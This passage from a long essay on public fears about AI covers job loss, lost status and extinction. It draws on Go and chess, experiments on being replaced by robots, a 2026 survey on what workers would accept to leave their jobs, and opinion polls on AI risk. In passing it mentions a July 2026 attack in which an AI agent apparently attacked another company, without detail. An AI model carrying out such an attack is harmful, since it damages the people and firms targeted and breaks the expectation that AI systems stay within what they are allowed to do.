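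Lee Sedol's retirement is weak evidence on its own. He had also quarrelled with Korea's Go association over fees, and younger players had overtaken him. Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player in 2017, lost all three of his games against AlphaGo that year but kept competing. In a 2023 study of professional games going back to 1950, Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that players made better and more original moves after AI surpassed them.

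Chess shows that a skill can stay popular long after machines surpass humans at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and today a free program on a phone could beat any grandmaster. Yet Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, though many of those accounts are surely dormant. Players compare themselves with other people, so a grandmaster's personal standing is as high as it ever was.

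That depends on keeping computers out of the game. In 2022, Magnus Carlsen left a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann and later accused him of cheating. The affair made headlines around the world, though Niemann denied cheating in that game. It mattered to spectators because they care little for a brilliant move if a computer found it. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, lets them consult computers. Nearly all of its top games now end in a draw, and the format attracts little attention.

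The popularity of chess suggests that people will go on valuing human performances, but most jobs aren't performances, so chess offers less reassurance about whether people will still be needed. Nobody needed the checkmates themselves, so computers didn't take a useful role away from the players. A patient with a suspicious scan, however, needs the right diagnosis and may not care whether a person made it.

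Mathematics is somewhere between a game and a job, since mathematicians enjoy the struggle but also want the result. In January 2026, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, reported that AI tools had solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős more or less on their own, after some feedback on a first attempt. He was perhaps more interested in how quickly the tools could write and rewrite an explanation of the proof. The next month, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research, to test whether AI could answer them. They stressed that the questions tested only the last stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and the approach.

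Both responses put much of the value of mathematics in something other than finding proofs. Mathematicians made this distinction long ago, though the LessWrong post might call it one more line redrawn after a machine had crossed the last one. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking far more cases than a person could. William Thurston wrote in a 1994 essay that the controversy over their proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. AI doesn't make that wish pointless, and may help to satisfy it. Still, AI has become much better at mathematics since early 2026, so the stages of research that seemed safe then may not remain so.

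The responses also came from people with secure reputations. A doctoral student is in a worse position if a program solves her thesis problem overnight. Mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first, so she loses a chance to earn personal standing.

Thurston's essay describes how one person's success can drive others out of a field. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject and advised students to avoid it, though he thought plenty of interesting work remained. He came to believe that his colleagues had wanted understanding, and a part in reaching it, more than finished results. In his next big project he took more care to explain his methods and leave room for others. A company with a theorem-proving AI could also withhold results to leave people something to do, but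 anyone waiting for those results would have good reason to object.

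## Experiments that separate pay from standing

A job usually provides both income and standing, so it is hard to tell which one a worried worker fears losing. Psychologists and economists have tried to find out by changing one detail of an imagined future and comparing how people react, or by asking workers what they would accept in exchange for their jobs.

Several of these studies use a distinction from social psychologists' research on prejudice. A realistic threat is a perceived threat to safety, jobs or resources, and a symbolic threat is a perceived threat to identity, values or uniqueness. People who resent immigrants, for example, may say that immigrants take jobs and housing (a realistic threat) or that they are changing the national culture (a symbolic threat). Studies of machines often say "identity threat" instead of "symbolic threat". "Realistic" describes what people fear losing,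 not whether the fear is well founded.

These categories don't match the three fears exactly. Realistic threat includes both death and unemployment, so a high score doesn't show whether someone fears extinction or displacement. Symbolic threat is close to status fear, but it concerns a group. When the rival is a machine, that group is humanity, so the questions mostly measure worry about humanity's rank. They can miss self-threat, a threat to a person's sense of their own worth, which a translator might feel even if she doesn't care how humanity ranks.

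Researchers usually measure each threat by averaging people's ratings of a few statements. In *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023), a pilot study, 20 students rated five statements about realistic threat from AI and five about identity threat, before and after a lesson with ChatGPT. Both averages fell. The sample is too small to prove much about lessons, but the result illustrates a common difficulty in separating the two threats, which often rise and fall together.

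### Threats to humanity's rank

A 2017 study of robots by Jakub Złotowski and colleagues had the same problem. When a robot was described as autonomous, people saw more threat to human uniqueness and identity, but also to safety and resources. They also became more negative about robots in general and more willing to halt robotics research, according to the summary in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026). Because both kinds of threat rose, we can't tell which one turned people against the research. The study also came five years before ChatGPT, when few people had talked with a capable machine.

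Stories about AI tend to combine autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, with sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Pauketat and colleagues separated the two in four experiments, first released in 2025, in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience did more to make people attribute a mind to the AI and care how others treat AI systems, while autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening.

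This is a small piece of evidence about why people feel threatened by AI. Many people believe that humans have feelings and machines don't, so anyone who wants humans to remain unique should especially dislike a machine with feelings. An autonomous machine is more obviously a problem for someone who worries about control. But people also take pride in governing themselves, and participants who read about a sentient AI tended to assume that it was autonomous too. The main result concerns the threat from AI in general and doesn't separate harm from loss of status.

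Autonomy did not affect which policies participants preferred in these newer experiments, whereas in 2017 it increased support for halting research. People may find a machine threatening without wanting to ban it. The two studies also differ in subject, since a robot has a body and can physically hurt someone.

Other experiments examine how people defend humanity's rank. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported in 2023 that people who had learned about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. Pauketat and colleagues call this the "AI effect" and describe it as an effort to distinguish humans from machines that share human attributes. It resembles the habit of changing the definition of what is uniquely human whenever a machine meets the old one.

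Hurt pride is one explanation, but people could also have a less emotional reason to revise their views. Someone who thought reasoning set humans apart, and then learns that a program can reason, has evidence against that belief. Naming humour or friendship instead may simply be a sensible correction. Santoro and Monin's result also appeared early in the spread of chatbots, and readers today might find it harder to name attributes that AI seems to lack.

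Workers do something similar when they describe themselves to employers. PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* reports on experiments in which people chose skills to highlight in an imagined cover letter. Those who had read about automation were more likely to choose creative skills than those who had read about competition from foreign labour. Science and engineering students who had read about automation also tended to prefer training in creativity to technical courses. They may have wanted to feel irreplaceable, or they may have wanted to keep earning and thought creativity was the skill machines would take longest to learn.

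In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked about robots that match people perfectly in appearance and mind, to remove the practical differences between humans and machines. In the first of six experiments, 204 participants saw a picture of a present-day robot or of a human. The researchers told some of those who saw a human that the picture showed an advanced robot. People expected to feel less comfortable with the supposed robot than with the human, although the pictures came from the same set.

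In later experiments, participants denied that such robots had qualities such as consciousness, a soul or empathy, largely because the robots were not biological. De Freitas and colleagues see this as favouritism towards one's own species. A participant might answer that nobody knows whether a machine can be conscious, and that not being biological could be a good reason for doubt. One experiment partly meets this objection by describing the robots as capable of consciousness. People then felt more comfortable with them but were still concerned about human distinctiveness.

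People who insist that machines will always lack some human quality may be protecting humanity's rank, or may just want to use the machines without feeling guilty. In the last experiment, after participants learned that the robots worked in dangerous places, they became less willing to believe that the robots could understand harm, and less concerned about them morally. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to the way people who eat meat play down what animals can feel.

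In *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025), Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues surveyed 296 Polish students in early 2025. The more strongly students believed humans are unique, the less they liked the idea of generative AI as a coworker. The study concerns current kinds of AI, but it shows only a correlation. Students who dislike AI for other reasons, such as fear for their future jobs, may emphasise what makes humans special.

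### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

A cleaner way to separate pay from standing is to find a change that makes one loss worse and the other milder. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that losing a job to a robot rather than to another person seemed to hurt people's self-worth less but endanger their economic future more.

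Researchers asked participants to imagine a firm that wanted to cut costs by replacing its employees with either new staff or robots. They randomly assigned people to judge this as outsiders or to imagine that they were about to lose their own jobs (Boston University, *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot*, 2019). Across the initial studies, 67% of the outsiders preferred human replacements, compared with 40% of those who imagined losing their own jobs (Reynolds, *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, 2019). In one study of 300 people, the figures were 62% and 37%, according to Big Think.

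People's emotions followed the same pattern. Another 251 participants rated how sad, angry or frustrated they would feel. They expected to be more upset by robots than by human replacements when other people's jobs were at stake, but less upset by robots when their own jobs were. Granulo and colleagues also surveyed 296 manufacturing workers, about a third of whom expected technology to replace them soon, and found that they too would rather lose their jobs to robots than to other people. The research included 11 studies and more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019). People who had recently become unemployed showed similar effects, so the pattern isn't limited to imagined job losses.

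The explanation is that people compare themselves with other people more than with machines. A salesman who loses his job to a new colleague may conclude that the colleague is better than he is. If he loses it to software, the comparison seems less relevant, just as people don't feel like bad runners because a car is faster. Losing to software is worse for his income, though, because a colleague's advantage may be temporary and other firms may still want to hire him. Stefano Puntoni says in Erasmus University's *Most workers would prefer to be replaced by a robot* (2019) that people realise a machine's advantage could be permanent, which would make their skills obsolete.

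The worry about pay and the worry about standing moved in opposite directions, so they can't be a single fear. When people considered their own jobs, the difference in self-threat mattered more to their choice than the difference in economic prospects. But everyone in these scenarios loses their job. The experiments show that being replaced by a robot hurts people's pride less than being replaced by a human, but it could still hurt their pride badly.

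These experiments concern personal standing. Their results provide little evidence about whether people want to be needed, or whether they mind humanity losing its rank. The outsiders may have preferred human replacements less to defend humanity than because somebody still has a wage when a firm dismisses one person and hires another.

These studies also predate generative AI. Participants in 2019 were thinking of robots and software that few people would have compared themselves with. A copywriter who has watched a chatbot improve on her drafts for a year may well see it as a rival, as Lee Sedol saw AlphaGo. If so, losing her job to AI could now hurt her pride as well as her job prospects. One of the 2019 findings suggests otherwise. People felt less self-threat even when the replacement was a human who relied on technology such as AI, presumably because they could credit the technology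 for the newcomer's success.

The closest follow-up with generative AI instead tested how people spend after losing a job to AI or to another person. ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs* describes five experiments with 850 people. The scenarios included a junior programmer whose job ChatGPT threatened. Among participants who lost their job to AI, 41.8% chose products with large logos, compared with 23.9% of those who lost it to a person. Those replaced by a person gave more to charity (an average of $10.30 versus $7.19). In one experiment, participants actually lost their place in a task before choosing.

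The researchers' explanation is that losing a job to AI makes people feel powerless, while losing it to a person makes them feel excluded. On this account, people buy large logos, which display status, to regain a sense of control. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict Granulo and colleagues, although they may seem to suggest that AI damages standing more than people do. Control is distinct from pay and standing, although it affects both, and the 2019 studies did not focus on it. The experiments don't repeat the earlier test of self-worth, and they don't show whether people now compare themselves with AI.

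Christoph Fuchs, who co-wrote the 2019 study, thought employee representatives might resist automation less strongly than outsourcing. He also suggested that people who lose jobs to robots need new skills more than help with their self-esteem. Both suggestions depend on self-threat staying low, which is the part of the result that generative AI is most likely to change.

### What workers would accept to leave

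The translator in the earlier test had to imagine keeping her income for life without working. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked real workers a similar question and let them name a price. Julian Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the research. The pollster More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in June and July 2026, in roughly equal numbers from the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India.

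Workers first rated how important various things were to their working lives, and Jacobs then sorted most of the workers into four profiles. Transactional workers care most about pay and benefits. Intrinsic workers want purpose, learning or a chance to contribute to society. Community workers value belonging and company, and status-driven workers value social status or recognition. The profiles are spread fairly evenly across income groups and between white-collar and manual jobs, but they differ by country. About 10% of the British and American workers he classified are status-driven, compared with 22% in Denmark and 27% in India.

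Next, Jacobs offered workers a guaranteed income if they would leave their jobs. The offer started at 60% of their current salary and rose in steps of ten percentage points to 120%, with benefits such as healthcare and pensions preserved. About three-quarters would leave for 100% or less. A fifth refused even 120%, and this share was similar among people with low and high incomes.

| Profile | Share of classified workers | Median income accepted, as a share of salary | Refused 120% | Would seek paid work or start a business |
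|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | 80% | 23% | 46% |
| Transactional | 26% | 70% | 14% | 39% |
| Community | 23% | 70% | 17% | 46% |
| Status-driven | 17% | 60% | 17% | 55% |

The medians leave out everyone who refused all the offers. Including them raises each median by ten points but doesn't change their order. The last column comes from a separate question about what people would do if they lost their job and received a basic income, a regular payment that doesn't depend on working.

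These prices don't directly measure how much people value their work. In Jacobs's model, the lowest income a worker will accept to leave her job equals her salary, plus what everything else about the job is worth to her, minus what she would gain by leaving. Suppose she earns $50,000, values her job's purpose and company at $10,000 a year, and values her freedom at $25,000. She will leave for $35,000, or 70% of her salary. Someone with the same salary who gets nothing else from her job and values her freedom at $15,000 will give the same answer. A worker can therefore name a low price even if she would miss her job a great deal.

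This matters most for the status-driven workers, who asked for the least. A median of 60% means that at least half of those who accepted an offer took the first one, and some of them might have settled for less. Jacobs had predicted that status-driven workers would ask for more than transactional workers, as they should have if standing were just another benefit of having a job.

One likely reason is that status-driven workers weren't planning to give up work. More than half said they would look for a job or start a business if they had a basic income, whereas 79% of transactional workers would turn to leisure such as rest, hobbies or travel. For people who want recognition, a guaranteed income can pay for a risky attempt at a more prestigious career. But after Jacobs adjusted for differences such as age, income and country, 49% of status-driven workers planned further paid work or a business,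 barely more than the 47% of intrinsic and community workers. Those two groups asked for more money, so plans to keep working can't be the whole explanation.

Jacobs adds that status-driven workers seem less attached to their current role and are the most confident of finding an equally good job elsewhere. Standing is also easier to replace in a new job than some other rewards. A manager who cares about prestige may find a better title at another employer, whereas a nurse who cares about her patients can't take them with her.

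The question was also about leaving voluntarily. Someone who leaves with a guaranteed income can tell friends that she chose to, which she couldn't say if her employer had replaced her with AI. So the low price that status-driven workers put on leaving doesn't show that they would suffer least if AI took their jobs. Granulo and colleagues' experiments come closer to that situation, because their participants imagined losing a job against their will.

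The gaps between profiles are also smaller than the gaps between their medians. After the same adjustments, intrinsic workers who accepted an offer asked for 78% of their salary on average, transactional workers for 76% and status-driven workers for 74%. These averages leave out people who refused every offer, which understates intrinsic workers' attachment because almost a quarter of them refused. When Jacobs allowed for the refusals, intrinsic workers' lead over transactional workers grew from about two percentage points to between 4.6 and 5.8. On a salary of $60,000, 5.8 points is about $3,500 a year.

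The refusals are hard to interpret. Offers stopped at 120%, so the survey can't distinguish someone who would have taken 130% from someone who would never leave. Workers might also refuse because they expect promotions. Jacobs doubts that this explains much, since the youngest workers, who have the most raises ahead of them, asked for the least on average. Some people may refuse because they don't believe anyone would pay a guaranteed income for life, which would make their refusal about security instead of purpose.

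No respondent had to leave a job, and Jacobs acknowledges that people may overstate their attachment when their answer has no consequences. Another weakness is that the status profile rests on a single question, while the others use two or three. Almost a third of the classified workers gave their highest score to more than one kind of reward, and Jacobs placed them in whichever profile was rarer at that score. A worker who rated both pay and status "very important" could therefore count as status-driven. The Indian sample came from an online survey and is mostly urban and highly educated, though the main patterns also hold in the other three countries.

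The answers are also correlational. A boring job may teach people to care only about pay. Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them asked for less money to leave, which makes sense if they expected to lose the job anyway. But gloomy people might both expect the worst from AI and accept low offers, and Jacobs can't rule this out.

He also wanted to know whether lost standing could explain why welfare payments have not stopped workers hit by automation from turning to right-wing populist parties. The evidence is mixed. Among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those in the three profiles defined by valuing more than pay expected AI to do more damage to politics. But people's intentions to vote for right-wing or populist parties hardly differed between profiles.

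A survey experiment by the economist Milena Nikolova comes closer to testing the wish to be needed, and it measures what people did, not what they say they would do. When she attributed work to AI, participants found the task slightly less meaningful and were 13% less likely to contribute a slogan of their own. Contributing was voluntary, so worries about pay can't easily explain the drop, but losing interest in writing a slogan is much less serious than losing interest in a career.

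## What people say they fear when asked

Jacobs asked workers what they would accept in exchange for their jobs, but pollsters usually just ask the wider public what worries them about AI. The results appear to conflict. Hardly anyone brings up jobs in one survey of Americans, while job loss is the most common fear in every state in another. The share who worry about AI escaping control or threatening humanity ranges from less than a fifth to almost three-quarters. Opinion shifted between these surveys, but much of the disagreement comes from how the pollsters asked.

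### Three ways of asking

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Pew found that 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, and asked about half of this group to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answers, at 27%, were about AI eroding human abilities and connections. Most of these people feared that AI would make us dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, 17% human control over AI, and 11% misuse by people such as scammers.

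Job loss appears further down the full table of results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025). Only 9% of those asked named it, the same share as named AI taking over. Pew asked only people who saw high risks, so that is about 5% of all adults.

For a survey that Anthropic (2026) published in June, the pollster YouGov showed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over a list of 20 possible harms in November and December 2025. Respondents flagged the ones that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first, at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (losing the ability to think for oneself) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. A rogue AI came last, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI, though it gains little from reporting that most people think AI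 will lead to job losses.

Some polls ask about one danger at a time. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Six months earlier, another Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities.

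| | Open answers | List | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollster | Pew Research Center | Anthropic, with YouGov | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| When | June 2025 | November–December 2025 | March and September 2026 |
| Job loss | 9% | 64% | 70% expect fewer jobs |
| AI out of control, or a threat to survival | 9% AI taking over, 8% no control over AI | 27% rogue AI | 73% concerned about human survival |

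Job loss ranked far ahead of the danger from AI itself only when people were given a list. In Pew's open answers, job loss and an AI takeover tied. Quinnipiac's two figures are almost equal, although one measures what people expect and the other what concerns them.

### Why the format matters

A mother might worry most about her son letting a chatbot do his homework, somewhat less about her job, and a little about extinction. Asked for her main reason for worrying, she writes about the homework. Given a list of concerns, she selects dependency and job loss but not rogue AI. When a pollster asks her directly about human survival, she says she is somewhat concerned. Her views are the same throughout, and each answer places her in the largest group of respondents.

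Open answers show what comes to mind first, which earlier questions can influence. Judging by the order of its published results, Pew had already asked people whether they could recognise pictures and text made by AI, and how much control they had over AI in their own lives. Just before the ratings of benefits and risks, it asked how concerned they were that people's ability to do things on their own would get worse. These topics resemble the three most common groups of open answers, and none of the earlier questions mentioned jobs. The order may therefore have made job loss a less common answer, but measuring the effect would require repeating the survey with the questions in a different order.

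Another poll, Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), gives some support to Pew's findings. Its chapter on why people consider AI unsafe covers misinformation, malicious use, lack of control and dependence before jobs. But people don't usually describe unemployment as "unsafe", so the question's wording may also have steered them away from that answer.

Lists have a different bias, because anyone who doesn't flag a harm counts as unworried, so mild concerns easily drop out. This probably undercounts worry about remote dangers more than worry about familiar ones. For harms that people did flag, though, Anthropic set a low bar, counting every rating from "somewhat worried" upwards. The other items on a list matter too. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults that also asked about political chaos, military use and the replacement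 of personal relationships. More than 70% were concerned about jobs, but jobs were not the top concern.

Answers also depend on whose job the question is about. In a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, 72% were not concerned that advances in AI would eliminate their own job or reduce their hours, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. People can expect AI to destroy many jobs and still feel safe in theirs. Some of the fear of displacement in polls is therefore fear for other people or for the economy.

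### What 73% means

Quinnipiac asked about AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone could reasonably be concerned about that whether they think the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. The answers therefore show how many people worry about this possibility, but not how likely they think it is.

In a poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, respondents rated the risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of the 2,064 respondents thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Without the moderate answers, the total is 37%, close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned. The match may be partly luck because the questions differ, but a bit over a third is a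 better estimate of how many Americans strongly feared extinction that month than either headline figure.

People seem to report more concern about human extinction when a survey names AI as the cause. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI alone. Yet an earlier survey of 20,810 adults, in April 2023, had found 46% concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov, 2023). The difference may be due to the surveys' timing, but people also tend to worry more about a danger once somebody has named it.

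In an earlier YouGov poll, 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. More thought so of nuclear weapons (70%), world war (67%) and an act of God (62%), and a quarter thought so of an alien invasion. Some of these answers probably express unease rather than a considered forecast.

Broad questions avoid some of these problems but reveal less. Pew researcher Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that Pew tries to keep its questions free of jargon and at a "broad attitudinal level". Most people can understand a question about whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited, but the answer "concerned" doesn't distinguish fear of losing a job from fear of human extinction.

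### How much the summer of 2026 changed

Anthropic's survey took place before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and the public warnings of September. Quinnipiac's poll on human survival came after both, so some of the 46-point gap between 27% and 73% may reflect a real change of opinion.

A Fox News poll from just before that summer suggests that the change was not the main reason. In *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 52% of 1,004 registered voters surveyed in late February and early March 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Fox offered no middle option such as "somewhat concerned", so mildly worried people had to choose a side. Even so, the share was almost twice as high with a direct question as it had been with Anthropic's list three months earlier, and no AI agent had yet made headlines by attacking another company.

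YouGov's question about AI ending the human race has the longest record. Concern was 46% in April 2023, 43% that November, and 36% in a late-2024 survey, described by MarketingProfs, that used the same wording. For 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. If moderates fell in between, concern among all adults rose by 8 to 25 points after late 2024. Even a 25-point rise would account for only a little more than half of the 46-point gap, and some of it may have come before the summer.

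More general attitudes have moved little since 2023. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, the first after ChatGPT's release. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew's latest reading, from 22 to 28 June 2026, predates the July attack, but Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed. In September, 53% expected more harm.

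Over the same period, Americans became more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In August 2024, 64% told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By June 2026, 71% said so, and only 5% expected more jobs. Pew asked the same question both times, so changes in format or wording can't explain the rise.

### Who worries more

In 2023, YouGov found that 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals worried about AI ending humanity. Three years later, the conservative share was 44% and the liberal share had risen to 61%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI in general very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

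The Fox News poll found the reverse six months earlier. Very conservative voters were the most likely to fear that AI would take control of humans (63%), and Republicans were also above average, at 58%. The wording may matter, since losing control to machines might alarm people who already distrust distant authorities. Politicians had also taken sides by September, and many voters take their cue from politicians they trust. The Blaze notes that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and that President Trump had rejected the idea.

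These fears differ only modestly between left and right. In the Politico poll, 72% of people on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% on each side thought it almost certain. In Anthropic's survey, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans feared for jobs. Travis M., writing for Clearer Thinking, describes a study with data from October 2025 in which people rated 16 concerns about AI. Political alignment had no significant effect on their overall level of concern, and a model based on demographics explained only 8% of the variation.

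Experience with AI seems to matter more. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. Daily users may have learned what AI can't do, or cheerful people may be quicker to adopt it. YouGov's earlier poll on threats to humanity showed the opposite pattern for extinction, which concerned 63% of frequent users and 37% of people who never used AI tools. Frequent users were probably a more unusual group then, and more likely to follow news about AI.

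Education has the opposite effect from experience. Americans with postgraduate degrees were almost ten points more worried about job loss than those with no more than a high school education. This fits the payroll data, in which graduates are more exposed to AI.

### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually anxious about AI. Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about it. The median shares were 34% more concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*. In the United States, about half were more concerned. Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks were about as worried as Americans, while South Koreans and Indians were more optimistic.

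These figures don't show what people in each country are worried about, and the American rankings may not hold elsewhere. People may fear displacement less where unemployment benefits are generous, and more where many families depend on call centres. Worry seems to be growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the warnings of September 2026.

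### Misuse and false information

Many of the most common worries fall outside extinction, displacement and status, including the fear that people will use AI to hurt other people. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the same order from a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, which asked about the two dangers separately. Anthropic's respondents also chose criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than rogue AI. Because these three polls agree despite using different formats, this ranking is better supported than the ranking of fears about jobs and survival.

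Pew's open answers are a partial exception, with 17% about control and 11% about misuse. But not everyone who mentioned control was thinking of a rebellious machine. A man in his sixties quoted in Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* complains mainly about institutions, saying that society will be "too slow to regulate and control AI".

Misuse can lead to losses that the three fears already cover. A terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone, and anyone who dreads this fears extinction. Some of the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll may have had such a case in mind. Most misuse is on a smaller scale, though, and can cause harm that the three fears leave out. Another of Pew's respondents worried about criminals who fake people's voices to steal identities or frame the innocent. Such a fraud can take a victim's savings without threatening her job,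 her standing or humanity's survival.

False information is a further harm, because people can spread it without meaning to and AI systems can produce it by mistake. In the Fox News poll, 80% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI is eroding trust in news and social media, far more than feared it would take control. Chapman University included AI in its annual survey of American fears for the first time in April 2026. AI harming politics ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. AI harming the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%. A public that can't agree on what happened will find it harder to govern itself, so the worry about false information is closer to the fear of losing self-government than to any of the three main fears.

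People also worry about AI's effect on the environment, Democrats more than Republicans. In an Associated Press poll that Common Dreams summarises, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about this, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

### Is losing skills a loss of status?

About half of Americans (51%) told Pew that they were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. More than half (53%) expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, including 61% of adults under 30 and 42% of those aged 65 and over. Half expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% expected it to make them better.

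The fear of losing skills differs from status fear, though the two may sound alike because both are about human abilities and pride. Losing a skill is a harm in itself, while status depends on how people compare with others or whether others need them. Lee Sedol lost status in his own eyes when AlphaGo beat him, but he lost no skill. People can also lose a skill without losing status. If everybody relied on satellite navigation and slowly forgot how to find their way, nobody would fall behind their neighbours, but they would all be lost when the signal failed.

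Pew's respondents illustrate both concerns. A woman in her thirties wrote that overcoming obstacles is "essential to forming our character". She would presumably object to an easier life even if no one's status changed. A teacher in her forties came closer to fearing a loss of status when she listed curiosity and creativity among the human traits that AI is "slowly taking over from us".

The two losses can also happen together. If the translator stops practising because a program does the work, she gradually loses both her skill and the standing it gave her. She could recover the skill by translating a page every morning, but that wouldn't restore her lead over beginners who use the program. Losing skills can make other fears worse too. Employees who can't work without AI have less to bargain with, and people who can't check its answers are less likely to notice when it misleads them.

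So far, people seem to fear this decay more than they experience it. In Anthropic's survey, only about a fifth of those who worried about cognitive dependency said that losing AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future. But disruption is a poor measure of lost skill. An office worker may miss a convenient tool without having lost any ability, and a student who never learned to write an essay may not realize he lacks the skill. In Anthropic's separate interviews with 81,000 users of its Claude models, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to report having seen such decay first-hand.

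Fear of losing human status hardly appears in these polls, partly because pollsters seldom ask about it. Pew's nearest category, that AI will "make us less human", accounts for 3% of the open answers. Indirect questions suggest that people care whether a human did the work. When Pew asked respondents to imagine a painting they really liked, 49% said they would like it less if they found out that AI had made it, and 38% said the same about a song. Worries about errors can't easily explain this, because a painting doesn't have to be accurate.

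People also want humans involved in some practical work. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% wanted both a person and AI to read their medical scans, even if AI alone had proved more accurate. Only 3% would rely on AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interprets this as distrust, and people may doubt that such proof could be reliable. Either way, patients may keep needing human doctors for longer than you would expect from error rates alone.

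### Slow down, but don't stop

Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans held this view in a poll published on 8 October, and that worries about AI cross party lines. CBS found that very few would halt AI completely, because most think the United States has to develop it faster than China and hope for medical and scientific breakthroughs.

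Answers about slowing AI development also depend on the options offered. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing development, 31% favoured continuing and the rest didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably accept a milder option if a pollster offered one. When Anthropic let people pick their top three measures from a longer list in late 2025, only 27% included slowing development for safety. More chose making companies legally liable for harm (47%) or putting safety before growth (44%).

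More people support rules for AI than support any particular pace of development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Only 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 71% of all respondents and 68% of Republicans wanted the government involved.

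Protecting jobs by law is less popular, even though many people expect jobs to disappear. According to The Argument, voters oppose banning automation in most industries, with exceptions only for software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already the most exposed to AI.

In the CBS survey, worry about jobs was especially strong among people who thought the government should restrict AI. But those who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways, so support for restrictions doesn't show which fear motivates it.

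## Whether one fear disguises another

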